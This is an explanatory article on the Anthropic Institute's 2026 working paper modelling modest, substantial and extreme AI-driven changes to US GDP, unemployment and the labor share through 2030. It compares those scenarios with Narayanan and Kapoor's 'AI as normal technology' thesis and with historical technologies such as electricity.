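# The Modest, Substantial and Extreme Scenarios in the Anthropic Institute's 2026 Economic Paper

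## The working paper and the model behind it

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, is a working paper on how artificial intelligence could change the US economy between 2026 and the start of 2030. It sets out three scenarios, called modest, substantial and extreme change. By the end of the period, gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent higher in the substantial one and 32.4 percent higher in the extreme one. All three results come from the same economic model, and they differ because the authors set seven of its inputs differently in each scenario.

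### Authors and release

The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, released the paper in September 2026. Anthropic set up the Institute to tell the public what the company learns as it builds AI, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads it. Anton Korinek, the first author, is on leave from a professorship at the University of Virginia, and Charles Jones is on leave from Stanford. SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, a notice from Stanford's institute for economic policy research, mentions Jones's earlier work on how "weak links" in a work process could hold back growth even when AI does much of the rest. The model uses that idea throughout. The other three authors are Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory.

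Anthropic sells AI, so it has a stake in how people picture AI's economic effects. The authors state that the views are their own and not necessarily Anthropic's, and eighteen outside economists commented on a draft. Their comments led to at least two changes in the model, which now lets AI raise the return to capital and lets wages diverge between the occupations AI affects and the rest. Anthropic did not ask the reviewers to endorse the conclusions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reports that one reviewer, Ben Moll, rejects predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade, the kind of growth the extreme scenario depicts.

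The paper came out with an online scenario explorer and a survey of 10,980 US adults. The explorer, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, lets readers change the inputs and see how the results change. Respondents' typical answers to the survey, put through the model, give results near the substantial scenario. Outsiders have already used the explorer's code. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) ran it over ten years to see what happens to workers' total income. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because their model leaves out robots, and that omission matters much more over ten years.

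### What "scenario" means here

Each scenario in the paper consists of a set of input values and the results the shared model produces from them. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the three scenarios or present them as predictions. The substantial scenario is therefore not a central forecast, although readers may take it for one because it falls between the other two. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, McCrory said the scenarios were meant for planning and that people have some influence over which future occurs.

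Using one model for all three scenarios makes them easier to compare. Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude, and they come from such different frameworks that readers can hardly tell where two forecasters disagree. Here, a reader who finds the modest result more plausible than the extreme one can identify the input they would change. But a flaw in the shared structure would affect all three scenarios, and comparing them would not reveal it.

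Choosing the values still takes judgment. Some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment than a scenario, while others thought the modest one was too low given the data so far. The authors say only that nobody can rule out any of the three today.

### Tasks, and why slow work holds back the rest

The model divides the economy into tasks. A task is a type of work, such as reviewing contracts, and a task instance is one performance of it, such as reviewing a single contract. Each instance goes to labor or capital, whichever is cheaper. Capital means machines, buildings, software and the computers that run AI.

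AI enters instance by instance, so one firm's contracts can go through an AI system while another firm's do not. The explorer illustrates this with a nurse's day. AI cannot bathe a patient, but it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions. Economists call this augmentation, because a person still does the work and gets more of it done. AI might also chart the patient's vital signs outright, which is automation. In the model, that instance then moves from labor to capital. New work may also appear, such as checking how well an AI system sorts incoming patients by urgency.

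Total output depends on how well a surplus of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution (σ), the percentage by which purchases of a good rise relative to other goods when its relative price falls by one percent. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5. If AI makes contract review 10 percent cheaper relative to everything else, the economy uses only about 5 percent more of it relative to everything else, so total spending on contract review falls. Tasks with an elasticity below one complement each other, so more of one makes the others more valuable but does not replace them.

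At 0.5 the paper's formula for output reduces to a simple one:

$$\frac{1}{Y} = \sum_i \frac{\omega_i}{q_i}$$

Here Y is total output relative to its starting level, ω is each task's share of spending at the start, and q is how much of that task the economy performs relative to the start. If half of all work, by value, doubles in quantity while the other half stays the same, 1/Y is 0.25 + 0.5, or 0.75, and output rises by a third. If the first half grows tenfold instead, output rises by 82 percent. Even an unlimited supply of the first half could only double output, because the quantity of the other half is unchanged. In the full model, workers and machines shift toward the lagging work, which eases the limit but does not remove it.

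The same elasticity applies between two instances of one task. In contract review, for example, each contract is a separate instance. The model treats labor and capital as perfect substitutes within an instance, so an AI review of a contract can replace a lawyer's review of the same contract. But a quick review of one contract does not replace the review of another that is still waiting for a lawyer.

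The evidence for 0.5 in particular is thin. The value traces back to an estimate by the economist Anders Humlum across three broad groups of occupations, a much coarser level than single contract reviews. Other published estimates range from below one to above one. If the value were above one, the weak-link logic would reverse, and spending would shift toward the work that AI made cheap.

### Two groups of workers

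Workers in the model belong to one of two groups. The first group, 62.4 percent of US employees, works in cognitive occupations, which are management, professional, sales and office jobs. The explorer's term for them is "knowledge workers". The remaining 37.6 percent work in all other occupations, including building, care, food preparation and transport, and AI does not directly affect their tasks.

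AI affects the non-cognitive occupations indirectly. If engineers and permit offices finish their paperwork faster, more construction projects can start, and demand for builders rises. In the model, workers therefore move from cognitive occupations to the others. The move takes time, since a person who loses an office job has to find an opening, usually in a field where they have no experience. That delay raises unemployment above its normal level and causes part of the gap in pay. The cognitive wage falls gradually toward the level at which firms would employ everyone, and firms lay people off while it is too high.

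Splitting the whole labor market into two groups is bound to misplace some workers. The explorer's text names nursing as an occupation less exposed to AI that displaced coders might switch into. But Korinek and colleagues place the official category of healthcare practitioners on the cognitive side, and US statisticians count registered nurses in that category. So in the model, a coder who becomes a registered nurse stays in the group that AI affects.

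### Log points, the labor share and total factor productivity

The paper gives many of its quantities as natural logarithms, in units called log points. A productivity gain of 0.30 log points means that output per unit of cost is multiplied by e^0.30, a rise of about 35 percent. Log points and percentages nearly agree for small changes (0.02 is about 2 percent), but the difference grows with the size of the change, and 0.80 means a rise of about 123 percent. Economists use log points because successive changes can be added. Two gains of 0.30 make 0.60, which is a rise of about 82 percent, while adding the two 35 percent gains would give only 70.

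The labor share is the part of national income that workers receive. The paper sets it at 60 percent before AI, with the other 40 percent going to the owners of capital, and calls 60 percent the conventional value for the United States. Axios reports a record low of 53 percent for the second quarter of 2026. Statisticians measure the share in several ways, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict, but the model's labor share will probably start from a different level than a headline statistic.

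Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of economic growth that remains after subtracting what more labor and more capital contributed. Suppose an economy grows by 2 percent in a year while its labor force grows by 0.33 percent and its capital by 2 percent. With a weight of 0.6 on labor and 0.4 on capital, labor contributes 0.6 × 0.33, or 0.2 points, and capital contributes 0.4 × 2, or 0.8 points. The remaining 1 point is TFP growth. Nobody observes it directly. It stands for better methods, better designs and anything else that lets the same people and machines produce more.

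### The economy without AI

Korinek and colleagues measure every scenario against a no-AI path, a comparison economy in which AI never arrives. On this path, the stock of ideas makes labor 1.67 percent more productive each year and the labor force grows by 0.33 percent, so GDP grows by 2 percent a year. GDP starts at 100 in 2024 and reaches 112.7 at the start of 2030. In the modest scenario, GDP at that point is 1.6 percent higher, or about 114.5.

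Everything else on the no-AI path stays constant, with the labor share at 60 percent, unemployment at 3.8 percent, and the return to capital, after depreciation, at 6.5 percent a year. This makes the comparison clean but artificial, since the US labor share had been declining for decades before AI. If that decline continues for reasons unrelated to AI, the actual labor share will move toward the substantial scenario's even if AI has done little. The scenarios will also be hard to check in 2030, because GDP without AI will still be an estimate.

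### The inputs that differ

Korinek and colleagues sort the inputs into two families. One is the pace of AI, meaning how fast its abilities and its use advance:

- affected mass (m), the share of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay, that AI can affect;
- diffusion share (d), the share of the instances of those tasks that people or firms actually do with AI;
- gain per task (a), the productivity gain on an instance done with AI, in log points.

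The other family is disruptiveness, meaning how hard a given amount of AI is on workers:

- automation share (ψ), the share of AI-performed instances that AI does outright, the rest going to a worker with AI's help;
- reinstatement ratio (ρ), the amount of new human work that appears for each unit of work automated;
- search discount (μ), how effective a job search outside one's old occupation group is, compared with a search inside it;
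- posting speed, the share of their shortfall of workers that the growing occupations advertise each month.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | | | | |
| Affected mass (m) | 0.14 in all three | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Diffusion share (d) | 0.10 in all three | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gain per task (a) | 0.30 / 0.35 / 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
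| **Disruptiveness** | | | | |
| Automation share (ψ) | as in 2030 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Reinstatement ratio (ρ) | as in 2030 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Search discount (μ) | as in 2030 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Posting speed, per month | as in 2030 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A search discount of 0.17 means that a search in the other group is 17 percent as effective as one in the worker's own group, so, despite the name, a lower number makes switching harder. From the modest to the extreme scenario, three of the four disruptiveness inputs get worse for displaced workers. The fourth, posting speed, changes in their favor because employers in the growing occupations advertise jobs faster.

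The model does not tie a fast pace to high disruptiveness, but the authors chose to raise both together. Explorer users can pair extreme capabilities with mild automation, or the reverse. In a footnote, the authors combine the substantial scenario's pace with extreme disruptiveness and a capital stock that is slow to grow. In that case, GDP still rises, but workers' total income falls below the no-AI path, which doesn't happen in any of the three main scenarios.

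The remaining settings are the same in all three scenarios. They include the elasticity of substitution, the speed at which the cognitive wage adjusts, and the elasticity of capital supply (ε), which is the percentage by which the capital stock grows for each one percent rise in the rental rate of capital. The authors set ε at 3.

### How the inputs move between 2026 and 2030

The affected mass and the diffusion share follow S-shaped curves, which mathematicians call logistic. Growth is slow at first, fastest at the halfway mark, and slow again near a ceiling. For the affected mass the curve is

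$$m_t = \frac{\bar{m}}{1 + e^{-\kappa (t - t_m)}}$$

where m̄ is the ceiling, κ sets the steepness and t_m is the date of the halfway mark. The ceiling is 0.624, all the work of the cognitive occupations. The diffusion share has a curve of the same shape with a ceiling of 1, at which AI takes part in every instance it could. Once the ceiling is in place, two points determine the whole curve. The authors use a reading for mid-2026, which they base on measurements of AI use, and an assumed value for the start of 2030, three and a half years later.

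In the extreme scenario, the affected mass passes half its ceiling in early 2028, well within the period. It reaches that point at about the start of 2030 in the substantial scenario and around 2035 in the modest one. The modest scenario has the same limit on what AI can eventually reach as the other two, but approaches it later. These curves are also why, according to the paper, nearly all of the divergence comes after 2027.

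All three scenarios use the same mid-2026 readings for m and d. Their product, 0.14 × 0.10, means that AI takes part in 1.4 percent of the economy's task instances at that point. The other inputs differ between scenarios from the start. The gain per task changes linearly over time, and in mid-2026 it is already 0.30, 0.35 or 0.45, depending on the scenario. The automation share is constant within each scenario, so automation already makes up half of AI's work in mid-2026 in the modest scenario and nine tenths in the extreme one.

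Each quantity has only one true value in mid-2026, so the scenarios disagree about the present as well as the future. The disagreement about gains has little visible effect so far. AI's contribution to TFP is approximately the labor share times m times d times a, which comes to about 0.25 percent in mid-2026 with the modest gain and 0.38 percent with the extreme one. No national statistic could detect a difference of an eighth of a percentage point. But the same inputs multiply a much larger volume of AI work by 2030, and better measurement of today's gains could narrow the range well before then.

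### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out robotics, and this omission affects its structure more than any other. In the model, AI affects only cognitive tasks, and demand for people rises in all other occupations. Capable robots would increase output but also eliminate some of the jobs that displaced office workers are supposed to move into.

The model also leaves out demand. It computes what the economy can produce and assumes that someone will buy it. In an ordinary downturn, people who lose their jobs spend less, and other people lose their jobs as a result. Korinek and colleagues say their model cannot produce this loop, and Nolan makes this the main reservation about the GDP figures. The omission matters little in the modest scenario, where hardly anyone loses work. In the extreme scenario, total unemployment reaches 11.9 percent, and the omission probably makes the results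 too favorable. Several reviewers noted that the model also ignores the demand created by building data centers, which would have the opposite effect.

The model leaves out business cycles and financial crises, either of which could outweigh AI's effects for a year or more. It also leaves out policy responses, such as retraining workers, taxing capital or extending unemployment benefits. Axios adds political obstacles to the list, such as local opposition to data centers and demands to pause AI development. The model also excludes catastrophic risks from AI, so no such catastrophe occurs even in the extreme scenario.

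The model makes several simplifying assumptions about individual workers. Everyone within a group earns the same wage, and a laid-off manager who finds work in construction earns the full construction wage from the first day. Studies cited in the paper find that displaced workers typically take pay cuts of ten to twenty percent in their next job, with the largest losses among those who change occupation. The model leaves out those losses, as well as differences by age, region or skill, so it can show how many people are between jobs but very little of what each of them loses by changing jobs.

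## The three scenarios in 2030, and what "normal technology" means in the modest one

At the start of 2030, the US economy without AI would produce goods and services worth about 33.5 trillion dollars a year at 2025 prices. AI adds roughly half a trillion dollars to that in the modest scenario, just under 3 trillion in the substantial one and almost 11 trillion in the extreme one.

| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
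|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, percent above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| GDP, trillions of 2025 dollars | about 33.5 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| GDP growth over the final year, percent | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Unemployment, percent of all workers | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Labor share, percent of income | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |

The dollar totals for the three scenarios come from Anthropic's online explorer. Dividing each by its percentage gap gives the no-AI total. The other figures come from Korinek and colleagues.

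In the modest scenario, AI takes part in 4 percent of all task instances, and its effects would be hard to find in national statistics. Unemployment is 0.1 percentage points above normal. Cognitive occupations have lost 0.5 percent of their jobs since mid-2026, and the average wage is 0.7 percent higher than it would be without AI. Growth is 0.4 percentage points faster, a difference that ordinary year-to-year swings would hide.

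In the substantial scenario, AI could do about half of all cognitive work, but people use it for only two fifths of what it could do, or 12 percent of the economy's task instances. Pay in cognitive occupations is 0.3 percent lower than it would be without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 5.9 percent higher. Unemployment among cognitive workers rises from 2.9 to 4.5 percent. The labor share falls by about four percentage points in under four years. Korinek and colleagues note that the United States took four decades after 1980 to lose slightly more.

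In the extreme scenario, AI takes part in 30 percent of task instances, equal to about half of the work that cognitive employees did in 2025. Cognitive occupations have 21.5 percent fewer jobs than in mid-2026, and 17.9 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Total unemployment is 11.9 percent, higher than the annual peaks after the global financial crisis (just under 10 percent) and during the pandemic (about 8 percent). Cognitive workers who still have jobs earn slightly less than they did in mid-2026, while wages in all other occupations are a third higher than they would be without AI.

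The labor share can fall without workers as a whole earning less. Multiplying GDP by the labor share puts workers' combined income between 20 and 20.5 trillion dollars on all four paths, including the one without AI. In the extreme scenario, almost everything AI adds to GDP goes to the owners of capital.

### Levels, growth rates and doubling times

The percentages in the table's first row show how far output in each scenario is above output without AI, not how fast it grows. At 2 percent annual growth, the modest gap equals about ten months of growth, the substantial gap four years and the extreme gap fourteen. Without AI, the economy would not reach the extreme scenario's start-of-2030 output until about 2044.

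The growth rates cover only the twelve months before January 2030, when growth is fastest. From mid-2026 to the start of 2030, growth averages about 4 percent a year in the substantial scenario and a little under 10 percent in the extreme one. The explorer's text describes the substantial economy as growing at twice its normal rate. That fits the average, but the final year's 5.4 percent is closer to three times the normal 2 percent.

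These rates are also log changes. Growth of 15.4 on this scale multiplies GDP by e^0.154 in a year, an ordinary increase of 16.6 percent. The time an economy takes to double at a steady log growth rate g is

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{g} = \frac{0.693}{0.154} \approx 4.5 \text{ years}$$

Mistaking 15.4 percent for an ordinary annual rate would give 4.8 years instead of 4.5. The same formula gives about 13 years for the substantial scenario's final-year rate, 29 years for the modest one and 35 years without AI. These doubling times assume that growth holds at its final-year pace. The scenarios stop in January 2030, so no economy in the paper actually doubles in 4.5 years.

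### When the paths separate

The scenarios stay fairly close together until the end of 2027 because the affected mass and the diffusion share both follow S-shaped curves. AI's share of task instances starts at 1.4 percent in all three scenarios. By the start of 2028, it has risen to 2.2 percent in the modest scenario, 3.9 percent in the substantial one and 7.5 percent in the extreme one. Two years later, the figures are 4, 12 and 30 percent, so about four fifths of the final gap between the scenarios opens in the last two years.

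AI's share of the work is the affected mass multiplied by the diffusion share. Both are rising, so a small lead in each becomes a large lead in the total. In the extreme scenario, the affected mass grows 1.7-fold and the diffusion share 2.4-fold between the start of 2028 and the start of 2030, which quadruples the amount of work that AI takes part in.

Even so, the authors expect the next year or two to show which scenario is unfolding, according to Axios, though unrelated economic shocks could obscure the early signals. They expect direct evidence of AI's abilities, spread and productivity gains to distinguish the scenarios before GDP does.

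### Comparisons with earlier technologies

In its explorer, Anthropic compares the modest scenario to the internet, which brought real gains, but gradually and within the normal range for new technologies. In the substantial scenario, AI matters more than the internet or the railroad did. Axios made a stronger comparison for that scenario, to the internet and electricity arriving at once. The extreme scenario has no precedent in either account.

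These comparisons are loose, and they mix timescales. Railroads changed the American economy over many decades, while the substantial scenario covers three and a half years. The paper's more precise yardstick for the substantial scenario is the 4.7 percent growth of 1999, the fastest year of the dot-com boom. Growth of 5.4 percent would exceed that but would not be a record, since the US economy grew by around 6 percent in 2021. That growth came during the recovery from the pandemic slump, whereas the substantial scenario has no slump to recover from.

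The comparison with the internet may overstate AI's effect on growth in the modest scenario. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) estimates that broadband internet added about one percentage point a year to US growth in the late 1990s. Few American homes had broadband before 2000, so that point probably came from computers and communications as a whole. But even half of it would exceed the 0.4 points that AI adds in the modest scenario's final year. On these numbers, AI adds less to growth in the modest scenario than computers and communications did in the best years of the last technology boom, which gives some support to the reviewers who found the scenario too low.

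The Bennett School post also cites China as a rough precedent for the extreme scenario, because it grew from a poor agricultural society into a high-technology economy in a quarter of a century. China grew by roughly 10 percent a year in its fastest decades, about the extreme scenario's average from mid-2026 to 2030. But China could adopt machines and methods that richer countries already had. The United States would have to grow that fast using technology that nobody has used before, which no rich country has done.

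### Two meanings of "normal technology"

In their conclusions, Korinek and colleagues write that AI in the modest scenario acts like a "normal technology" over the next five years. They mean that AI changes GDP, wages and employment only a little by 2030, and the phrase does not imply anything about its effects in 2040.

The phrase "normal technology" is better known from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In their view, a normal technology can still transform society, as electricity and the internet did. They use the word "normal" to present AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and to reject the picture of it as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

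Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, present "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They offer this as the median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it.

They argue that change will be slow because it happens in stages. Researchers first develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. People learn to use the product, and eventually organizations, laws and business models change to suit it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan names a speed limit for every stage. Many products fail because a model that can do a task cannot yet do it reliably. Users face learning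 curves, and safety concerns hold back use where mistakes are serious. A better model speeds up the first stage much more than the others.

The thesis therefore doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep improving fast, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the thesis. They cite air traffic control as a case where better technology doesn't remove the barrier, since it still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernizing. They also report that AI often speeds up parts of a workflow that weren't holding it back, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place. The weak links in the Anthropic Institute paper's model have a similar effect.

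Narayanan and Kapoor expect large changes to work. In his slides, Narayanan predicts that generative AI will mediate most knowledge work, and that most human tasks will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling how it does it. He compares this to the Industrial Revolution, which redefined nearly all work. He and Kapoor differ from others in the pace they expect. Tawil, reviewing the debate over AI and jobs for the Carnegie Endowment, places them among "the patient", who expect AI to displace and complement workers gradually over several decades or longer. Narayanan and Kapoor have since applied the argument to single occupations. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from June 2026 on why AI has not replaced software engineers and won't.

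The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI gradually becomes able to substitute for people in much of what they do, however long that takes. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They say in the guide that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as an exception.

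### Electricity, the slow transformation

The internet is normal in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and its economic effects were also small enough to resemble the modest scenario. Narayanan notes in his slides that the internet now mediates most knowledge work and has wiped out some professions, yet has had only small effects on productivity.

Electricity took decades to affect productivity growth. The standard account comes from the economic historian Paul David, and *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarizes his figures. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Factory electrification took about forty years to become widespread. Productivity growth then rose by five percentage points in the 1920s,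 which David linked to the spread of electric motors.

According to David, quoted in *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT*, the delay arose because factory owners could not profit from replacing plants that still worked and had been designed around water and steam power. The quality of the motors had little to do with it. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work the IMF (2025) describes, found that the gains from steam had also come slowly, appearing only after 1830, more than half a century after James Watt's engine. Until then, the industries that used steam were too small a share of the economy to have much effect on the whole, and the full benefits required moving workers into factories.

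In the paper's sense, electricity was a normal technology in 1899 and for several years afterward, because its effect on national output was still small. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term more broadly, to cover electricity's whole history, including the transformation of the 1920s, because society absorbed it through decades of investment and reorganization.

In its use of AI, the modest scenario is about ten years behind the extreme one. If the model's curves for the affected mass and the diffusion share are extended to 2040, AI takes part in about 29 percent of the economy's task instances in the modest scenario, nearly the 30 percent that the extreme scenario reaches in 2030. The GDP effects would still differ, because the modest scenario assumes a smaller gain on each task and less automation. Robots or new policies could also change the outcome before 2040.

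A slow start doesn't guarantee a large effect later, though. Krugman thinks electrification is a good comparison and says it helped economists predict the delayed payoff from information technology. But he gives equal weight to the disappointingly early end of the productivity boom that followed in the 1990s and 2000s. If AI's economic effect looks modest in 2030, AI could be at the stage electricity had reached in 1899, or the economy could already be getting most of what AI will ever add.

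### What 2030 could settle about the thesis

If the paper's modest scenario came true in 2030, it would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction but would be weak evidence for their explanation. In that scenario, AI has a small effect partly because its abilities are limited and partly because adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute slow effects to the time that adoption and reorganization take, even when abilities advance quickly. If AI turned out to be less capable than expected, GDP would look the same, but their argument would not have been tested.

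A closer match to Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" thesis would combine the extreme scenario's affected mass of 0.50 with the modest scenario's diffusion share of 0.20. AI would then take part in 10 percent of task instances, compared with 12 percent in the substantial scenario. With every other input at its modest value, the paper's formulas put GDP about 4 percent above the no-AI path, between the modest and substantial results. So AI could be a "normal technology" in their sense even if its effects in 2030 exceeded those in the modest scenario. The strongest evidence for their thesis would be a wide gap between what AI can do and what people use it to do.

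The substantial scenario, if it came true in 2030, would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's transformative effects will take decades. AI's share of the work it can do would have risen from 10 to 40 percent in three and a half years, and growth would have passed that of the dot-com boom. Narayanan and Kapoor also told critics in 2025 that the world in 2027 would look pretty much as it did in 2025, but that forecast is a weaker test because most of the change in the paper's scenarios comes after 2027.

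It is less clear whether a substantial 2030 would refute the thesis as a whole. In the guide, they say that its core is an account of how technology affects society, not a claim about any specific effect of AI. On this account, AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which gives institutions many chances to shape the results. That could still be true in a substantial 2030. They concede that the claim strikes many readers as almost a tautology, and such a weak claim is hard to contradict with any GDP figure. The essay's more specific predictions have little to do with output. For example, it predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

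Narayanan and Kapoor would also dispute that the substantial scenario for 2030 lies halfway between their view and its opposite. Korinek and colleagues treat rival views of AI as different settings of the same few inputs, so a reader can choose a value in the middle. Narayanan and Kapoor compare their thesis with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, and argue that the two rest on incompatible accounts of cause and effect. They warn that mixing the two risks inconsistency, and that their own account, if wrong, is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. The model does little to resolve this disagreement because it takes the speed of adoption as an input, and that speed is what Narayanan and Kapoor are trying to explain.

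Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that improves its own design or builds its successors. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that such systems would still run into limits outside the technology, but they acknowledged in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrives. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity of that kind occurs. He took the possibility seriously, but maintained that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. An extreme 2030 would be difficult to reconcile with that view, because AI would have gone from doing a tenth of the work it can do to doing three fifths of it in three and a half years, despite the habits,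 organizations and laws that he expects to slow it down.

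## Capability: how much work AI can affect

To calculate the affected mass, Korinek and colleagues weight each task by its share of all pay in 2024, then add up the weights of the tasks that AI can do or help with. Suppose contract review accounts for 0.1 percent of all pay. Once AI can review contracts, or help a lawyer review them, the affected mass rises by 0.001, regardless of how many lawyers use it.

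| Affected mass, percent | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of all work | 14 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 62.4 |
| Of cognitive work | 22 | 32 | 48 | 80 | 100 |

The second row is the first divided by the ceiling. Anthropic uses this scale in its explorer, where it describes AI in the substantial scenario as "capable of doing half of all knowledge work". "Doing" is a little strong, because the affected mass also includes work in which AI can only assist a person.

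The 62.4 percent ceiling is the cognitive occupations' share of employees, although the affected mass is supposed to be measured by pay. The two shares are equal in the model because everyone starts on the same wage. In reality, managers and professionals earn more than average, so the cognitive occupations' share of pay is probably higher.

### Observed exposure, the source of the 14 percent

The mid-2026 value comes from a measure called observed exposure, which Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published at Anthropic in March 2026. McCrory is also an author of the scenario paper. They started from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations and their tasks, and matched work-related use of Claude to those tasks. As Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) set out in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, each task then gets a score:

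$$r_i = \mathbf{1}[n_i \ge 100] \times \mathbf{1}[\beta_i \ge 0.5] \times h_i$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first condition is that the task appears at least 100 times in the data, about 0.0025 percent of traffic. The second is that an earlier study rated the task as feasible for AI. The last factor, h, is 1 if Claude does the task outright, 0.5 if it only assists, and in between for a mixture. Massenkoff and McCrory average these scores within each occupation, giving more weight to tasks that take more working time.

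Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, score zero. Averaging across occupations, Korinek and colleagues get 0.22 for cognitive occupations, 0.01 for all others and 0.14 overall.

The second condition makes observed exposure partly a feasibility rating. A task that the earlier study rated as out of AI's reach cannot get a positive score, however much people use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions and AI exposure, makes the same point about a score of this kind and concludes that it cannot serve as independent evidence of adoption. The condition excludes little of the Claude use that Massenkoff and McCrory observed, since 97 percent of it was on tasks rated as feasible.

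### The feasibility ratings behind the 2030 values

That earlier study also supplies the range for 2030. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) asked whether access to a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. Each task got one of three answers: no, yes with the model alone, or yes with additional software built on it. The raters were the researchers, annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and GPT-4.

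The average share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up depends on how much credit the software-dependent tasks get:

| Credit for tasks that need added software | Human raters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Half | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Full | 0.46 | 0.55 |

Korinek and colleagues say their 2030 values of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 are at the low end, in the middle and near the high end of this range. The substantial value, 0.30, is about the share of work that raters in 2023 thought the models of the time could speed up, counting work that required software not yet built at half weight. The modest value for 2030, 0.20, is lower than that 2023 estimate.

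When Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the GPT-4 ratings, the number of US workers in occupations scoring above one half ranged from 5.5 million with no credit to 74.1 million with full credit. They argue that data can't settle how much credit is right, because that depends on how much unrealized potential should count as exposure today. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, used the same ratings to estimate that AI could do 90 to 99 percent of the work in jobs that make up more than a quarter of US employment.

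The ratings were rough from the start. Eloundou and colleagues called the 50 percent threshold somewhat arbitrary and acknowledged that their annotators did not come from a wide range of occupations. With half credit for software, the human raters and GPT-4 agreed on about two thirds of the labels. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), Mouchel and colleagues had a language model label tasks in a similar way without giving it evidence. Changing only the setting that controls randomness in the model's answers altered more than a fifth of the labels.

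The ratings' age is also a problem. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of these measures, finds that policy research still builds on the 2023 scores while newer methods get much less attention. The scenario paper also relies on the 2023 scores, using them for its 2030 values and, through observed exposure, for its 2026 value.

### Use at one end, feasibility at the other

The path of the affected mass starts from a measure of use and ends at a measure of feasibility. But the model already accounts for use through the diffusion share, so it counts use twice in mid-2026. For example, raters judged that AI could speed up authorizing prescription refills, but Massenkoff and McCrory did not observe Claude doing it. The 14 percent therefore excludes that task, although the model's definition would include it. The model then multiplies the 14 percent by a diffusion share of 0.10.

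Counting assistive use at half weight causes a similar problem. In the model, AI assistance brings the same gain on a task as full automation, and the automation share distinguishes the two. The affected mass should therefore count assisted tasks in full. Since h is never below one half, this correction could at most double the starting value, to 28 percent.

Both problems make the starting point too low. This mainly affects the path to 2030 and has little effect on GDP in 2030, which depends almost entirely on the 2030 inputs. Suppose AI could already affect 30 percent of all work in mid-2026, and the substantial scenario held that share constant. AI would then take part in 3 percent of task instances at the start, instead of 1.4 percent, and would still reach 12 percent by 2030. In the final year its share would rise by 3.4 percentage points instead of 4.9. Growth that year would be slower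 than the published 5.4 percent, and displaced workers would have had more time to move. The published paths therefore probably put too much of the change at the end.

Korinek and colleagues call the 14 percent conservative because assistive use counts only half, tasks with little AI use count as zero, and the data are from late 2025. Claude is also only one of several AI assistants that people use at work. These are good reasons to think that AI use is wider than the measure shows, but they don't account for tasks that AI could do but isn't yet used for.

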